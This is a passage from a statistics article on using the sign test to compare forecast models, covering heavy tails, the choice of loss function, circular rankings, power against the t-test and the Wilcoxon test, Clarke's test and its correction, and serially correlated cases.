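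Yatracos argues that many practitioners would want to know this before choosing. The statistician C. R. Rao went further. In his example, one estimator had a higher expected loss but was almost certain to be closer, with only a $10^{-23}$ probability of an exception, and he remarked that "a shrewd businessman may prefer" it. That preference is reasonable when the exception is so unlikely that nobody will ever see it, but in the 0.9 and 0.99 example the exception occurs one time in ten.

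Opponents of the criterion, led by Christian Robert, objected in 1993 that it can rest on a set of outcomes whose total probability is only slightly above 50%, and they hoped statisticians would stop using it. *Mean likelihood estimators* (2016) is more moderate. It treats closeness as suited to applications that need the estimate nearer the truth, and expected loss as suited to those where errors have an economic cost, and adds that it is often useful to look at both. The same advice applies to comparing forecasts.

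A second argument for counting wins is that a few outliers can dominate an average. In the earlier sign test example with twelve loss differences, A won ten cases by a total of 0.35 and lost two by a total of 0.80, so its average loss was 0.0375 higher than the other model's. If a faulty thermometer caused the two defeats, the count is the better guide to how the models compare. If they were real storms that A failed to forecast, they may be the most important cases in the sample. The loss differences would be the same in both situations, so the analyst has to find out what caused the defeats.

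Loss scales can also vary from case to case. Bolin and Wallin (2019), in *Local scale invariance and robustness of proper scoring rules*, show that an average CRPS gives more importance to observations with large uncertainty, which can lead to unintuitive rankings. For example, models A and B might forecast electricity demand for nine villages and a city. If A's CRPS is 1 megawatt lower than B's in every village but 20 megawatts higher in the city, A wins in nine places out of ten, yet its average loss is 1.1 megawatts higher because of the city alone. A company that supplies only such villages would be right to prefer A, but the operator of the whole grid probably would not.

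Losses on different scales can also be compared without counting wins. Bolin and Wallin propose a scaled version of the CRPS that is still a proper scoring rule. *fev-bench* (Shchur, Ansari and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 100 forecasting tasks, reports both a win rate and a skill score based on error ratios. The skill score compares two models using the geometric mean of their error ratios across tasks, with each ratio limited to between 0.01 and 100. Taking ratios removes the units but keeps the relative sizes of the errors, and the result can still favor a different model from the win count. If A's error is half of B's on two tasks and five times B's on a third, A wins two out of three, but the geometric mean of the ratios is $(0.5\times0.5\times5)^{1/3}=1.08$, so A's typical error is 8% higher. Shchur and colleagues therefore treat "no systematic advantage" and "no average error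 reduction" as separate null hypotheses.

The best technical argument for counting wins is that average losses can be unstable or may not exist. A heavy-tailed quantity has a tail index $\kappa$, meaning that the probability of a value larger than $x$ falls roughly like $x^{-\kappa}$. If $\kappa$ is below 2 the variance is infinite, and if it is below 1 there is no finite mean. Squaring a forecast error halves its tail index, so an error with $\kappa=3$ and finite variance can produce a squared-error loss with $\kappa=1.5$ and infinite variance. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) reports simulations showing that in such cases a standard test of the mean at the nominal 5% level can reject a true null hypothesis as often as 70% of the time, and that larger samples do not help.

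The problem also affects real comparisons. Frederiksen and colleagues studied forecasts of exchange-rate risk in emerging markets, where the loss differences appear to have infinite variance. By the standard test, one sophisticated model was significantly better than all nine competitors. When the researchers used critical values that allow for heavy tails, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that simple forecasts from a rolling window of past data were just as good.

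The win probability exists however heavy the tails are, and no single case can move the count by more than one. Heavy tails can also give the sign test more power than tests of the mean. Frederiksen and colleagues still tested the mean, but changed the critical values, which they calculated by recomputing the statistic on many shorter stretches of the data. That is better for a user whose losses accumulate, if the mean exists. An infinite mean may itself be informative. For example, if a model's log loss is infinite, a user who acted on its forecasts may have suffered a disaster that the sign test counts as one defeat.

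### When the winner depends on the loss

For point forecasts, which give a single value, the forecast closer to the outcome wins under both squared and absolute error. DelSole and Tippett relied on this when they compared sea surface temperature forecasts. The closer forecast also wins under any other loss that depends only on the distance from the outcome and rises with it, so the analyst doesn't need to choose among these losses before counting wins.

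The model that wins more often may still have the higher average loss. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no rain and a 40% chance of 10 millimetres. Model A always forecasts zero, the median, and model B always forecasts 4 millimetres, the mean.

| | A forecasts 0 mm | B forecasts 4 mm |
|---|---|---|
| Share of wins | 60% | 40% |
| Mean absolute error | 4.0 | 4.8 |
| Mean squared error | 40 | 24 |

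Model A has the smaller loss on every dry day and model B on every wet day, whether the loss is absolute or squared error, so the count of wins is the same under both. Mean absolute error and mean squared error rank the models in opposite orders, so the count can match only one of these rankings. Here it matches the ranking by mean absolute error.

The model with the closer forecast can lose a case if the loss depends on the direction of the error. Suppose A forecasts demand of 10 units, B forecasts 15, and actual demand is 12. A is closer, but if each unit of shortage adds 3 to the loss and each unit of surplus adds 1, A's loss is 6 and B's is 3, so B wins.

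The choice of loss can also change which of two distribution forecasts wins. Suppose the temperature is 12 degrees on a day when A gave probability 0.5 to 12 degrees and 0.5 to 20, while B gave 0.4 to 12 degrees and 0.3 each to 11 and 13. A wins under log loss, 0.69 to 0.92, because it gave the actual temperature a higher probability. B wins under the CRPS, 0.18 to 2.0, because the rest of its probability was close to 12 degrees. The p-value would be meaningless if an analyst tried both losses and reported the more favourable count, so the analyst has to choose the loss before comparing the forecasts.

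### Cases that are not alike

The sign test allows the loss difference to have a different distribution in each case. The difference might typically be about 0.01 in one case and about 10 in another. As long as the cases are independent, each difference has a median of zero, and there are no ties, each model is equally likely to win each case, and the number of wins has exactly the binomial distribution used to calculate the p-value. *Some Finite Sample Properties of the Sign Test* (Cai, 2021) traces this result to Wassily Hoeffding's work of 1952.

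Cai also proves that the two-sided sign test is unbiased if the differences are independent and share the same median, even when their distributions differ. A test is unbiased if its power is never below its level, so that it is at least as likely to reject a false null hypothesis as a true one. Statisticians already knew that the one-sided sign test is unbiased, because if every difference shifts upwards, some defeats become wins and no win becomes a defeat. In the two-sided test, the same shift also makes rejection in favour of B less likely, but Cai shows that the increased probability of rejection in favour of A outweighs this decrease.

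The proof applies to a version of the test that reaches exactly 5% by sometimes rejecting at random. With ten cases, the ordinary test rejects only if a model wins at least nine, while Cai's version also rejects about a third of the time when a model wins exactly eight. Few analysts would let a random number decide, but the result is still useful to them because the ordinary test is unbiased at its actual level of 2.1%. Its power against a very small advantage may, however, be below the nominal 5%.

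With a shared median, A's chance of winning may vary from case to case but must stay on the same side of one half. Suppose A wins 90% of summer cases and 10% of winter ones, and the analyst tests ten of each. A wins half the cases on average, but its number of wins varies much less than the number of heads in 20 fair coin tosses, so the test rejects only about 0.1% of the time. If the analyst drew all 20 cases at random from the two seasons combined, the number of summer cases would vary too, and the test would reject at its usual rate of 4.1%. Either way, an overall result of "no difference" would hide two large differences, and the analyst would learn more by examining the seasons separately. Independence matters even more, because Cai also shows that positively correlated cases make the test reject too often.

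### Majorities can be circular

With three or more models, pairwise counts may fail to produce a ranking. Add a model C to the calm, showery and stormy days, which are still equally common:

| Kind of day | Error of A | Error of B | Error of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Showery | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Stormy | 3 | 1 | 2 |

A beats B on calm and showery days, B beats C on calm and stormy days, and C beats A on showery and stormy days. These majorities form a circle in which each model beats the next on two-thirds of days, and with enough days all three will be significant under the sign test. Average errors cannot form a circle, because they are numbers on a single scale, and here all three equal 2 degrees. If each of C's errors were half a degree larger, C would have the worst average of the three, but every case would have the same winner, so C would still beat A two days out of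 three.

The majorities in such a cycle of three models cannot all exceed two-thirds. On any one case, "A beats B", "B beats C" and "C beats A" cannot all be true, so their probabilities add up to at most 2. Three models can therefore form a cycle with 55% majorities, but not with 70% majorities.

Liu and Zhou note that Pitman already knew closeness could be circular. They argue that cycles arise when several scale parameters are estimated together, so in general no estimator is closest. To ensure that one is, they consider only estimators that adjust every component by the same factor.

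How often cycles appear in practice depends on what counts as a vote. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) examined language models' results on 57 exam subjects and found at least one cycle in 51 of them. But the votes came from sets of three measures, such as accuracy, running time and length of output, and the search covered every such set and every trio of models. The sign test instead counts wins over many cases using a single loss function. *Game Arena* (2026) is closer to this. Eight language models played 31,472 games of Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, and the full set of pairwise results contained no cycles. Smaller samples of the games did contain cycles, which suggests that many of those seen in small data sets are sampling noise.

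Significance tests can fail to rank models even without a cycle. In DelSole and Tippett's comparison, FLOR-A was significantly better than CM2p1-AER, but neither differed significantly from NASA's model. These results are consistent because failing to detect a difference does not show that two models are equal.

Averaging each model's win rate over all its rivals always produces a ranking, but Shchur and colleagues warn that this average changes when a benchmark adds new models. In the table above, A, B and C all have an average win rate of 50%. If someone adds an exact copy of B and ties count as half a win, A rises to 56% and C falls to 44%, although C still beats A two days out of three.

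## Power compared with the paired t-test and the Wilcoxon test

The sign test ignores the margin of each win. Tests that use the margins can often detect the same advantage with fewer cases, although for some distributions of loss differences they need more. The comparisons below assume that the cases are independent.

### Three tests that use the margins

The paired t-test asks whether the mean loss difference is zero. It divides the mean $\bar d$ by its standard error, which comes from the standard deviation $s$ of the $n$ differences:

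$$t=\frac{\bar d}{s/\sqrt n}.$$

The analyst compares $t$ with Student's t distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, which looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. The p-value is exact if the differences are independent draws from one normal distribution. With enough cases, it is also approximately right for other distributions with finite variance, because the average of many independent draws is close to normal.

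The Wilcoxon signed-rank test replaces each loss difference with its rank by absolute size, from 1 for the smallest to $n$ for the largest, and adds up the ranks of the cases that A won. The null hypothesis is that the differences are symmetric about zero, so that a difference of any given size is as likely to favour A as B. Under this hypothesis, the rank sum has mean $n(n+1)/4$ and variance $n(n+1)(2n+1)/24$. If the differences are asymmetric, the test may reject even when their mean or median is zero.

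The sign-flipping randomisation test has the same null hypothesis but uses the actual margins, and its statistic is the sum of the differences. Under symmetry, every pattern of plus and minus signs on the observed margins is equally likely. The analyst computes the sum for all $2^n$ patterns, and the p-value is the share whose sum is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

Luger (2004), in *Exact Tests of Equal Forecast Accuracy*, shows that the sign test belongs to the same family. Every test in it uses a statistic of the form

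$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\operatorname{sign}(d_i)\,g(|d_i|),$$

where $g$ is a weight that never falls as the margin grows. A constant weight gives the sign test, the rank of $|d_i|$ gives the Wilcoxon test, and $|d_i|$ itself gives the sum. Luger's null hypothesis is that swapping the two models' forecast errors would leave their joint distribution unchanged, which makes the loss differences symmetric. The proof needs neither a finite variance nor identical distributions.

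With 30 cases there are more than a billion sign patterns, so Luger draws some at random. With 99 random patterns and the observed one, the observed sum is equally likely to take any of the 100 ranks if the null hypothesis is true. A test that rejects when the observed sum is among the five farthest from zero therefore has a size of exactly 5%, provided ties are broken at random. Drawing more patterns makes the p-value less noisy but isn't necessary for the correct size.

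### The twelve loss differences again

In the earlier example of twelve loss differences, A won ten cases by small margins and lost two by 0.50 and 0.30. The mean is −0.0375 and the standard deviation is 0.175, so the standard error is 0.051 and $t=-0.74$. In the Wilcoxon test, the ranks of A's ten wins sum to 55, and the ranks of its two defeats, 11 and 12, sum to 23.

| Test | For A | For B | Two-sided p-value |
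|---|---|---|---|
| Sign test | 10 wins | 2 wins | 0.039 |
| Wilcoxon signed-rank | rank sum 55 | rank sum 23 | 0.23 |
| Sign-flipping | total margin 0.35 | total margin 0.80 | 0.51 |
| Paired t-test | – | mean favours B | 0.47 |

The tests disagree because they give A's two defeats different weights. In the sign test, a defeat by 0.50 cancels one win. In the Wilcoxon test, it has 12 times the weight of A's narrowest win, and in the sum used by the t-test it has 50 times the weight. The case for A weakens as the defeats get more weight, and the sum favours B.

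But neither test based on the sum finds significant evidence for B. The two defeats pull the mean down, but they also account for nearly all of the standard deviation, so the standard error is large too. If A had lost the worst case by 5 instead of 0.50, the mean would be eleven times as far below zero, but $t$ would still be only −0.99. As a single difference grows, $t$ approaches 1 or −1, depending on its sign, and neither value is significant. The sign-flipping test has a similar limitation. In half of all sign patterns, the two large differences have the same sign, which puts the sum at least as far from zero as the observed one, so the p-value can't be below 0.5.

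These results don't contradict one another, since the tests have different null hypotheses. The data give fairly good evidence that A wins more often than B, but almost none about which model has the lower average loss, because two large defeats are too few to show how often such defeats happen.

### Efficiency in large samples

Comparing the power of two tests makes sense only if they test the same hypothesis. Suppose the loss differences are symmetric about a small value $\delta$, so that their mean and median both equal $\delta$. Let $\sigma$ be their standard deviation and $f(0)$ the height of their density at the centre.

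The t statistic is then about $\sqrt n\,\delta/\sigma$ on average. For the sign test, moving the centre from zero to $\delta$ turns a slice of defeats into wins. The slice has width $\delta$ and height about $f(0)$, so the win probability becomes $\tfrac12+\delta f(0)$. The number of wins exceeds $n/2$ by $n\delta f(0)$ on average, and dividing by the standard deviation $\sqrt n/2$ gives $2\sqrt n\,\delta f(0)$. Each test's signal grows with the square root of the number of cases, so the relative efficiency is the square of the ratio of the two signals:

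$$\left(\frac{2\sqrt n\,\delta f(0)}{\sqrt n\,\delta/\sigma}\right)^2=4\sigma^2f(0)^2.$$

An efficiency of one half means that the sign test needs twice as many cases as the t-test for the same power. The Wilcoxon test's efficiency relative to the t-test is $12\sigma^2\left(\int f(x)^2dx\right)^2$, which depends on the whole density instead of its height at one point.

| Shape of the differences | Sign test's efficiency | Sign test cases per 100 for the t-test | Wilcoxon test's efficiency | Wilcoxon cases per 100 for the t-test |
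|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.33 | 300 | 1.00 | 100 |
| Normal | 0.64 | 157 | 0.95 | 105 |
| Laplace | 2.00 | 50 | 1.50 | 67 |

A Laplace distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than a normal one. Its peak makes the sign test more powerful because many differences lie close to zero, where a small shift changes their signs, while the heavy tails weaken the t-test by raising the standard deviation. The two tests are about equally efficient under Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, where the sign test's efficiency relative to the t-test is 0.96. With four degrees of freedom, it rises to 1.13.

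Among symmetric distributions with a single peak, the uniform distribution gives the sign test its lowest efficiency relative to the t-test. If the density is never higher than $f(0)$, the variance is smallest when the density is flat, where it equals $1/(12f(0)^2)$. The efficiency therefore cannot fall below one third. It can be much lower for distributions with two peaks, because the density at the centre may be close to zero.

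Luger expects the sign and Wilcoxon tests to be less powerful than a test that uses the actual sizes of the loss differences. The table shows that this depends on the shape of the distribution of the differences. When the differences follow a Laplace distribution, their sizes are noisy enough that weighting cases by them reduces power.

### Squared errors

The formula assumes that a better model shifts every loss difference by the same amount. Squared-error losses don't behave like this. As Ashley (2003), in *Statistically significant forecasting improvements*, recalls, the difference between two squares is a product. For forecast errors $e_A$ and $e_B$,

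$$d=e_B^2-e_A^2=(e_B+e_A)(e_B-e_A),$$

so A wins when the sum and the difference of the errors have the same sign. Suppose the errors are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, and A's mean squared error is $k$ times B's. The win probability is then

$$w=\frac12+\frac1\pi\arcsin\frac{1-k}{\sqrt{(1+k)^2-4k\rho^2}}.$$

When $k$ is close to 1, the t statistic averages about $r\sqrt n$, where $r$ is the fraction inside the arcsine, and the sign test's $z$ averages about $(2/\pi)r\sqrt n$. The sign test's efficiency relative to the t-test is therefore $4/\pi^2$, or about 0.41, whatever the correlation between the errors. An analyst who compares squared errors of this kind needs about 247 cases with the sign test for every 100 with the t-test, compared with 157 when the loss differences are normal.

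Luger simulated pairs of normal forecast errors and compared their squares, using 5,000 data sets for each setting. One test was a small-sample correction of the Diebold-Mariano test, which for independent cases is arithmetically the same as the paired t-test. When the two models were equally accurate and their errors uncorrelated, this test rejected 3.2% of the time with eight cases and 5.7% with 64, at a nominal 5% level. The sign-flipping test's rejection rate stayed between 4.5% and 5.4% in every setting with independent cases.

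The next table shows Luger's results for the case where one model's mean squared error is half the other's, along with the sign test's power calculated from the formula for $w$. Luger adjusted the t-test's critical values to give the test a size of 5%.

| Cases | Correlation of the errors | Win probability | Paired t-test | Sign-flipping test | Sign test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0 | 0.61 | 22% | 22% | 7% |
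| 16 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 64% | 69% | 29% |
| 64 | 0 | 0.61 | 75% | 74% | 35% |
| 64 | 0.9 | 0.72 | 100% | 100% | 93% |

The sign test has less power partly because it rejects a true null hypothesis only 2.1% of the time with 16 cases and 3.3% with 64. Most of the gap in power comes from ignoring the size of the differences in loss. The sign-flipping test has almost as much power as the t-test, and its size is correct without the adjustment, which an analyst with real data could not make.

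Luger also compared forecasts of three-month treasury-bill rates. One model imposed a theory in which the six-month rate reflects expected three-month rates, and the other estimated the relationship freely. To avoid overlapping forecasts, Luger tested sets in which the forecasts were three months apart. In one set of 32 Canadian forecasts, the p-values depended far more on the choice of loss than on the choice of test. The t-test gave 0.011 for absolute errors and 0.28 for squared errors, and the sign-flipping test gave 0.009 and 0.32.

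In one set of 36 American forecasts, however, the two tests gave p-values of 0.69 and 0.997 for squared errors. A single dominant difference would explain this, as in the example of the twelve differences. If one difference is larger in absolute value than all the others combined, and the others all have the opposite sign, no sign pattern brings the sum closer to zero, so the sign-flipping p-value is 1.

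### Power with a limited number of cases

The efficiencies apply to large samples and small advantages. For a given number of cases, the analyst can calculate the sign test's power exactly from the binomial distribution. Suppose there are 20 cases and the loss differences are normal with a mean of half a standard deviation in A's favor. A then wins each case with probability 0.69 and needs at least 15 wins for the sign test to reject. The sign test's power is 0.38, compared with 0.56 for the paired t-test.

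Counting wins by fold gives the sign test far fewer observations. With ten folds, a model needs at least nine wins for a significant result at the 5% level. If model A has a 0.7 chance of winning each fold and the folds are independent, the power is only about 0.15. Folds are not independent, because their training data overlap, and statisticians have devised t-tests that correct for this.

To plan a comparison, the analyst can work backwards from the desired power. Under the null hypothesis, the share of wins has mean one half and standard deviation $0.5/\sqrt n$, so the two-sided 5% test rejects in A's favour when the share exceeds about $0.5+0.98/\sqrt n$. If the true win probability is $w$, the share has mean $w$ and standard deviation $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. It exceeds the threshold 80% of the time if the threshold lies 0.842 standard deviations below $w$. Solving for the number of cases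 gives

$$n=\left(\frac{0.98+0.842\sqrt{w(1-w)}}{w-\tfrac12}\right)^2.$$

This comes to 783 cases for a win probability of 0.55, 194 for 0.60 and 47 for 0.70. Dividing 2 by the square of $w-\tfrac12$ gives nearly the same answers and is easier to remember. Halving $w-\tfrac12$ quadruples the number of cases, so detecting a win probability of 0.51 takes almost 20,000.

The formula uses a normal approximation, whereas the exact power changes unevenly as cases are added, because the number of wins must be whole. At a win probability of 0.70, the exact power is 78% with 47 cases and 81% with 49. The formula also gives only the number of untied cases, so two models that tie on nine cases out of ten need a test set ten times that size.

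For normally distributed loss differences, a win probability of 0.55 corresponds to a mean of 0.126 standard deviations. To detect this with 80% power, the t-test would need about 500 cases and the sign test 783, the same ratio as the 157 to 100 in the table of efficiencies.

### How much held-out data is enough

Forecasters usually think in terms of error reductions, not win probabilities. Ashley asked how large a reduction in mean squared error must be to reach significance with a given number of held-out cases. If the two models' errors were normal and completely independent of each other, standard tables would give the answer. But errors on the same cases are usually correlated, so Ashley simulated pairs of error series with equal variances and recorded the ratio of sample variances that chance exceeded only 5% of the time. Converted into percentage reductions, the results for normal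 errors that are independent from case to case are:

| Correlation between the models' errors | 10 cases | 20 cases | 40 cases | 80 cases | 160 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69% | 54% | 41% | 31% | 22% |
| 0.5 | 64% | 49% | 37% | 28% | 20% |
| 0.9 | 41% | 29% | 21% | 15% | 11% |

Ashley concludes that a 20% reduction typically needs more than 100 held-out cases to be significant, and that a sample much smaller than 40 is unlikely to be adequate for any comparison. In the table, a 20% reduction needs only a little over 40 cases when the two models' errors are strongly correlated with each other. Correlation between successive errors usually makes the requirements stricter.

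These thresholds are the observed reductions needed for significance. If the true reduction equals the threshold, say 20%, the observed reduction will fall short of it about half the time, so the test has only about 50% power. Raising the power to 80% takes more than twice as many cases.

The sign test needs even more cases. Under the formula for normal errors, a 20% reduction in mean squared error gives a win probability of only 0.54 when the two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, and 0.58 when the correlation is 0.9. For 80% power, the sign test would need about 1,170 cases at the lower correlation and 305 at the higher one. Many forecasters would be pleased with a 20% reduction, but few economic series have a thousand independent quarters of data with which to detect it.

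Ashley checks the simulations against two published comparisons. The first covers forecasts of growth in the Dow Jones stock index over 96 quarters. A simple time-series model had a mean squared error 16% lower than a forecast of no change and 8% lower than a forecast of constant growth. The Diebold-Mariano test gave p-values of 0.06 and 0.22 respectively. Given the correlation of 0.83 between the errors, Ashley calculated that the ratio of variances would have to reach 1.21 for a significant result. That is a reduction of about 17%, slightly more than the 16% observed.

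The second comparison, between two models of American wheat consumption, seemed far more successful. Their mean squared errors differed by 19% over only 16 quarters, and Ashley's bootstrap test, which resamples the observed errors, put the p-value between 0.003 and 0.03. But both models made an extreme error in the third quarter of 1996. Without that quarter, the difference fell to 15% and the p-value range rose to between 0.03 and 0.14. Ashley argues that no test of mean squared error makes sense for these data, because such tests assume that all the errors come from the same distribution. The sign test does not need this assumption, but with 16 quarters it would detect a difference only if one model won at least 13 of them.

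### What a non-significant result means

Because the sign test has so little power, it often gives a non-significant result even when one model really is better. If A wins 60% of cases in the long run, a sign test on 20 cases will fail to reject about 87% of the time, and a test on 100 cases will still fail to reject more than half the time. A non-significant result therefore does not show that the models perform equally well.

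Suppose A wins 12 of 20 cases. The p-value is 0.50, and the exact 95% confidence interval for A's win probability runs from 0.36 to 0.81. The data are compatible with the two models being equally likely to win, but also with A winning four cases out of five, or B winning nearly two out of three.

To support a claim of equality, the analyst has to decide beforehand how small a difference would be unimportant, then show that the interval excludes any larger difference. If win probabilities between 0.45 and 0.55 count as practically equal, the whole interval must lie in that range. When the true win probability is exactly one half, an 80% chance of success takes about 1,050 cases, which is more than detecting a win probability of 0.55 requires.

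With a very large sample the opposite problem arises, because even a trivial difference becomes significant. Choi, Spencer and Miller (2026), in *Robust model selection using likelihood as data*, illustrate this with the velocities of 4,215 galaxies. As the sample grew, the usual model selection criteria favored ever more complicated models, although none of the candidates was exactly right. The paper instead treats each model's log loss on each case as data, estimates the mean losses and their uncertainty, and looks for the simplest model within a stated tolerance of the best. The analyst sets the tolerance as a fraction of the best model's improvement over a deliberately uninformative model. The sign test has no equivalent tolerance, because it ignores the sizes of the loss differences.

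### Clarke's test and its correction

The most widely used sign test on log losses comes from political science. Clarke (2007) proposed it in *A Simple Distribution-Free Test for Nonnested Model Selection*, where "nonnested" means that neither model is a special case of the other. The test takes the difference between the two models' log-likelihoods, the logarithms of the probabilities or densities they assign, for each observation and counts how many differences are positive. Quang Vuong's 1989 test uses the same differences, but divides their mean by its standard error and compares the result with a normal distribution. It is essentially a large-sample paired t-test on log loss.

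Clarke shows that in large samples the sign test is more efficient than Vuong's test if the distribution of the differences is highly peaked. The sign test's efficiency relative to the t-test is $4\sigma^2f(0)^2$. A high peak raises $f(0)$, and the sign test is more efficient once $f(0)$ exceeds $1/(2\sigma)$. In Clarke's simulations, many situations typical of applied research produced highly peaked differences, and the sign test had greater power in them. Clarke then used the sign test to compare two explanations of how domestic institutions affect foreign policy. The explanation that institutions promote norms that shape bargaining between elites did better than the explanation that they hold leaders accountable.

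Greater power is an advantage only if the two tests concern the same quantity. Vuong's null hypothesis is about the mean difference and Clarke's is about the median, so when the differences are asymmetric, the tests can favour opposite models and both be correct. This would happen in the earlier example of the overconfident forecast of 0.99.

Clarke's test also had a mathematical mistake, which Brück, Fermanian and Min (2023) corrected in *A corrected Clarke test for model selection and beyond*. Clarke took the p-value from a binomial distribution with probability one half, which would be right if both models were fixed in advance, but researchers normally estimate the models' parameters on the same observations that they then count. Brück and colleagues prove that the count is then not binomial, and does not generally become binomial even in very large samples. By 2023, roughly 300 academic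 works had cited Clarke's paper, in fields from accounting to medicine.

Brück (2023) explains in *Exchangeable Minimum-Infinitely Divisible Sequences* that this happens because the estimates make the cases dependent. Every observation influences the fitted parameters, which in turn influence which model wins each case. As the sample grows, the error in the estimates and the random variation in the share of wins both shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, so the effect of estimation never becomes negligible relative to that variation.

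A simpler count shows how large the effect can be. Among 100 values drawn from a normal distribution, the number above the true mean has a standard deviation of 5, as the binomial distribution implies. The number above the sample mean has a standard deviation of only about 3, because when the values happen to run high, the sample mean rises with them and keeps the count near 50. A binomial test of this second count would therefore reject far too rarely. With sufficiently heavy tails it would reject too often, because the sample mean varies so much that the count varies more than a binomial one.

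Brück and colleagues show that a suitably scaled version of Clarke's count is approximately normal in large samples if the two best-fitting models are clearly distinct. Its variance depends on the models and the estimates, so the analyst has to estimate it, either from numerical derivatives or by resampling the data. When the best-fitting models may coincide, they suggest replacing the all-or-nothing win with a smooth score that is one half when the likelihoods are equal and approaches 0 or 1 as the likelihoods move apart. A tiny change in the estimates then cannot switch the score from 0 to 1.

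Vuong's test is also unreliable for nearly identical models. If the two best-fitting models are the same, the log-likelihood differences shrink towards zero, and the ratio of their mean to its standard error no longer follows a normal distribution. Shi's *Non Degenerate Vuong Test* modifies the statistic so that one procedure has the right size whether or not the models overlap.

The correction to Clarke's test does not apply to a sign test on separate held-out data. Once the analyst has fitted both models and stopped adjusting them, the held-out cases cannot influence the parameters. If those cases are independent draws from the same population, model A has the same chance of winning on each one, and its number of wins is exactly binomial. The null hypothesis is about the two fitted models, including any errors in their parameters, so a forecaster choosing which fitted model to use needs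 this test. Clarke's null hypothesis is about the best version of each model, which is what matters to a political scientist comparing two theories.

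## When the cases are not independent

The sign test compares the number of wins with the number of heads in independent tosses of a fair coin, but wins in forecasting are often not independent. A model that forecasts a stalled area of high pressure well may win every day until the weather changes, and neighbouring towns have similar weather on any one day. Wins then cluster, and one model often finishes far ahead even when neither is more likely to win in the long run.

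Suppose that every weather pattern lasts five days, that the same model wins on all five days of a pattern, and that each model is equally likely to win the next pattern. Sixty days contain 12 patterns. A sign test on 60 cases rejects at the 5% level when either model wins at least 39 days. Here that happens whenever either model wins eight or more of the 12 patterns, which has a probability of 39%.

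### How correlation widens the count

Let $s_i$ be 1 if A wins case $i$ and −1 if B wins. If each model has an even chance, every sign has mean zero and variance 1. Suppose also that every pair of signs has correlation $r$. The number of wins is $K=n/2+\tfrac12\sum s_i$, so its variance is a quarter of the variance of the sum. The sum contributes $n$ variances of 1 and $n(n-1)$ covariances of $r$, which gives

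$$\operatorname{Var}(K)=\frac n4\big(1+(n-1)r\big).$$

If the cases are independent, the number of cases a model wins has variance $n/4$ under the null hypothesis. Correlation between cases multiplies this variance by a factor that grows with $n$, so a correlation too weak to notice between any two cases can invalidate the test in a large sample.

The signs are less correlated than the loss differences themselves. If two loss differences are jointly normal with mean zero and correlation $\rho$, they have the same sign with probability $\tfrac12+\arcsin(\rho)/\pi$, and therefore

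$$r=\frac2\pi\arcsin\rho.$$

For small correlations, $r$ is about $0.64\rho$. With 50 cases and $\rho=0.1$, $r$ is 0.064 and the variance of the win count is 4.1 times as large as for independent cases, so its standard deviation roughly doubles, from 3.5 to 7.2. The test still rejects when either model wins 33 or more cases, so the rate of false rejections rises from about 3% to roughly 30%.

Dividing $n$ by the extra factor gives the number of independent cases at which the share of wins would have the same variance. The next table uses $\rho=0.1$ throughout.

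| Cases | Equivalent independent cases | False rejections if independent | False rejections with $\rho=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.4 | 2% | 7% |
| 50 | 12.1 | 3% | 31% |
| 200 | 14.6 | 4% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 15.5 | 5% | 81% |

The equivalent number cannot exceed $1/r$, which is about 16 here. All pairs of cases can be equally correlated when every case shares some influence, such as one unusually wet summer. From more cases in that summer, the analyst learns more about which model suits wet summers, but very little about other years.

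Cai proves that, at any significance level below 25%, the sign test rejects too often whenever normally distributed loss differences are positively correlated. This holds even if only two cases are correlated, although the effect is then small. With ten cases, two of which have loss differences correlated at 0.5, the ordinary test's size rises from 2.1% to 2.6%. Negative correlation has the opposite effect in the variance formula, because wins and defeats then tend to balance.

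In a time series, correlation usually fades as cases get further apart. Joseph Gastwirth and Herman Rubin studied this situation in 1971, and *N = 1 Designs* (Toothaker, Banz and colleagues, 1983) quotes their figures for a correlation of 0.4 between neighbouring cases. At a nominal 5% level, the sign test rejected a true null hypothesis 11% of the time, and the t-test and the Wilcoxon test 14%. These figures match the large-sample rates for one-sided tests if the correlation is 0.4 at one step, 0.16 at two steps, and so on. The corresponding two-sided rates are about 15% for the sign test and 19% to 20% for the others. The sign test does slightly better because a correlation of 0.4 between loss differences becomes only 0.26 between their signs. When correlation fades like this, the false-rejection rate levels off as the number of cases grows, and collecting more data does not reduce it.

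### Correlation in real weather forecasts

Serial correlation in the losses matters only if it remains in the loss differences. Diebold and Lopez point out that both models' errors may be serially correlated for the same reason, so subtracting one loss from the other may remove the correlation.

Subtracting one model's losses from the other's can remove most of the correlation between successive cases. Geer (2015), in *Significance of changes in medium-range forecast scores*, compared versions of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) forecasting system using 1,885 paired forecasts, made twice a day from January 2011 to July 2013. The loss was the root-mean-square error in the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure surface, which reflects how well a forecast places large areas of high and low pressure. For five-day forecasts in the northern hemisphere, losses 12 hours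 apart had a correlation of 0.76, because errors are larger in winter and difficult weather lasts for days. The differences between two versions' losses had a correlation of only 0.15 at 12 hours and 0.07 at 24 hours, and almost none beyond that.

Even this weak correlation produced false results. One version, which Geer called Noise, differed from the control only in the order in which the computer added certain numbers. The tiny rounding differences grew, as small disturbances do in weather models, until the two sets of forecasts were visibly different. Neither version could really be better, so comparing them showed how often a test would find a difference that wasn't there.

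Geer divided these comparisons into 124 blocks of 60 forecasts and ran a t-test on each block. The middle 95% of the t statistics lay between about −2.5 and 2.5, instead of −2 and 2. A statistical model of the correlation gave a similar result, implying that confidence intervals should be 22% wider for forecasts 12 hours apart and 7% wider for forecasts a day apart. If the 22% figure is right, an uncorrected t-test at the 5% level rejects a true null hypothesis about 11% of the time. Geer did not use the sign test, but the arcsine formula converts the two correlations to correlations of 0.10 and 0.04 between signs, which would give the sign test a false-rejection rate of about 8%.

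A correction estimated from the sample under test can be badly wrong. In Geer's simulations with 360 forecasts, the widening factor had a standard error of 0.09, so the correction might widen the intervals by 12% in one experiment and 31% in the next. Correlation estimates from short samples also tend to be too low. Geer therefore recommends a fixed correction taken from a long run of similar forecasts, which is possible at a weather centre but not for an analyst with one short series.

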